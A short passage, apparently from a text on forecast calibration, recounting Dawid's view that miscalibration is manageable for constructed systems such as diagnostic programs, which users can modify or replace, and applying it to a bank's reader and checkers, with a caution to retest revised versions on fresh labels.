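Dawid thought the problem harmless for a constructed system, such as a medical diagnosis program. Its users never assumed it was infallible, so they can modify or replace it when its predictions conflict with the evidence. The bank's engineers can treat the reader and all its checkers the same way. But Dawid warned that revised forecasts may be no better calibrated than the originals, so the engineers would have to test the new version on fresh labels too.
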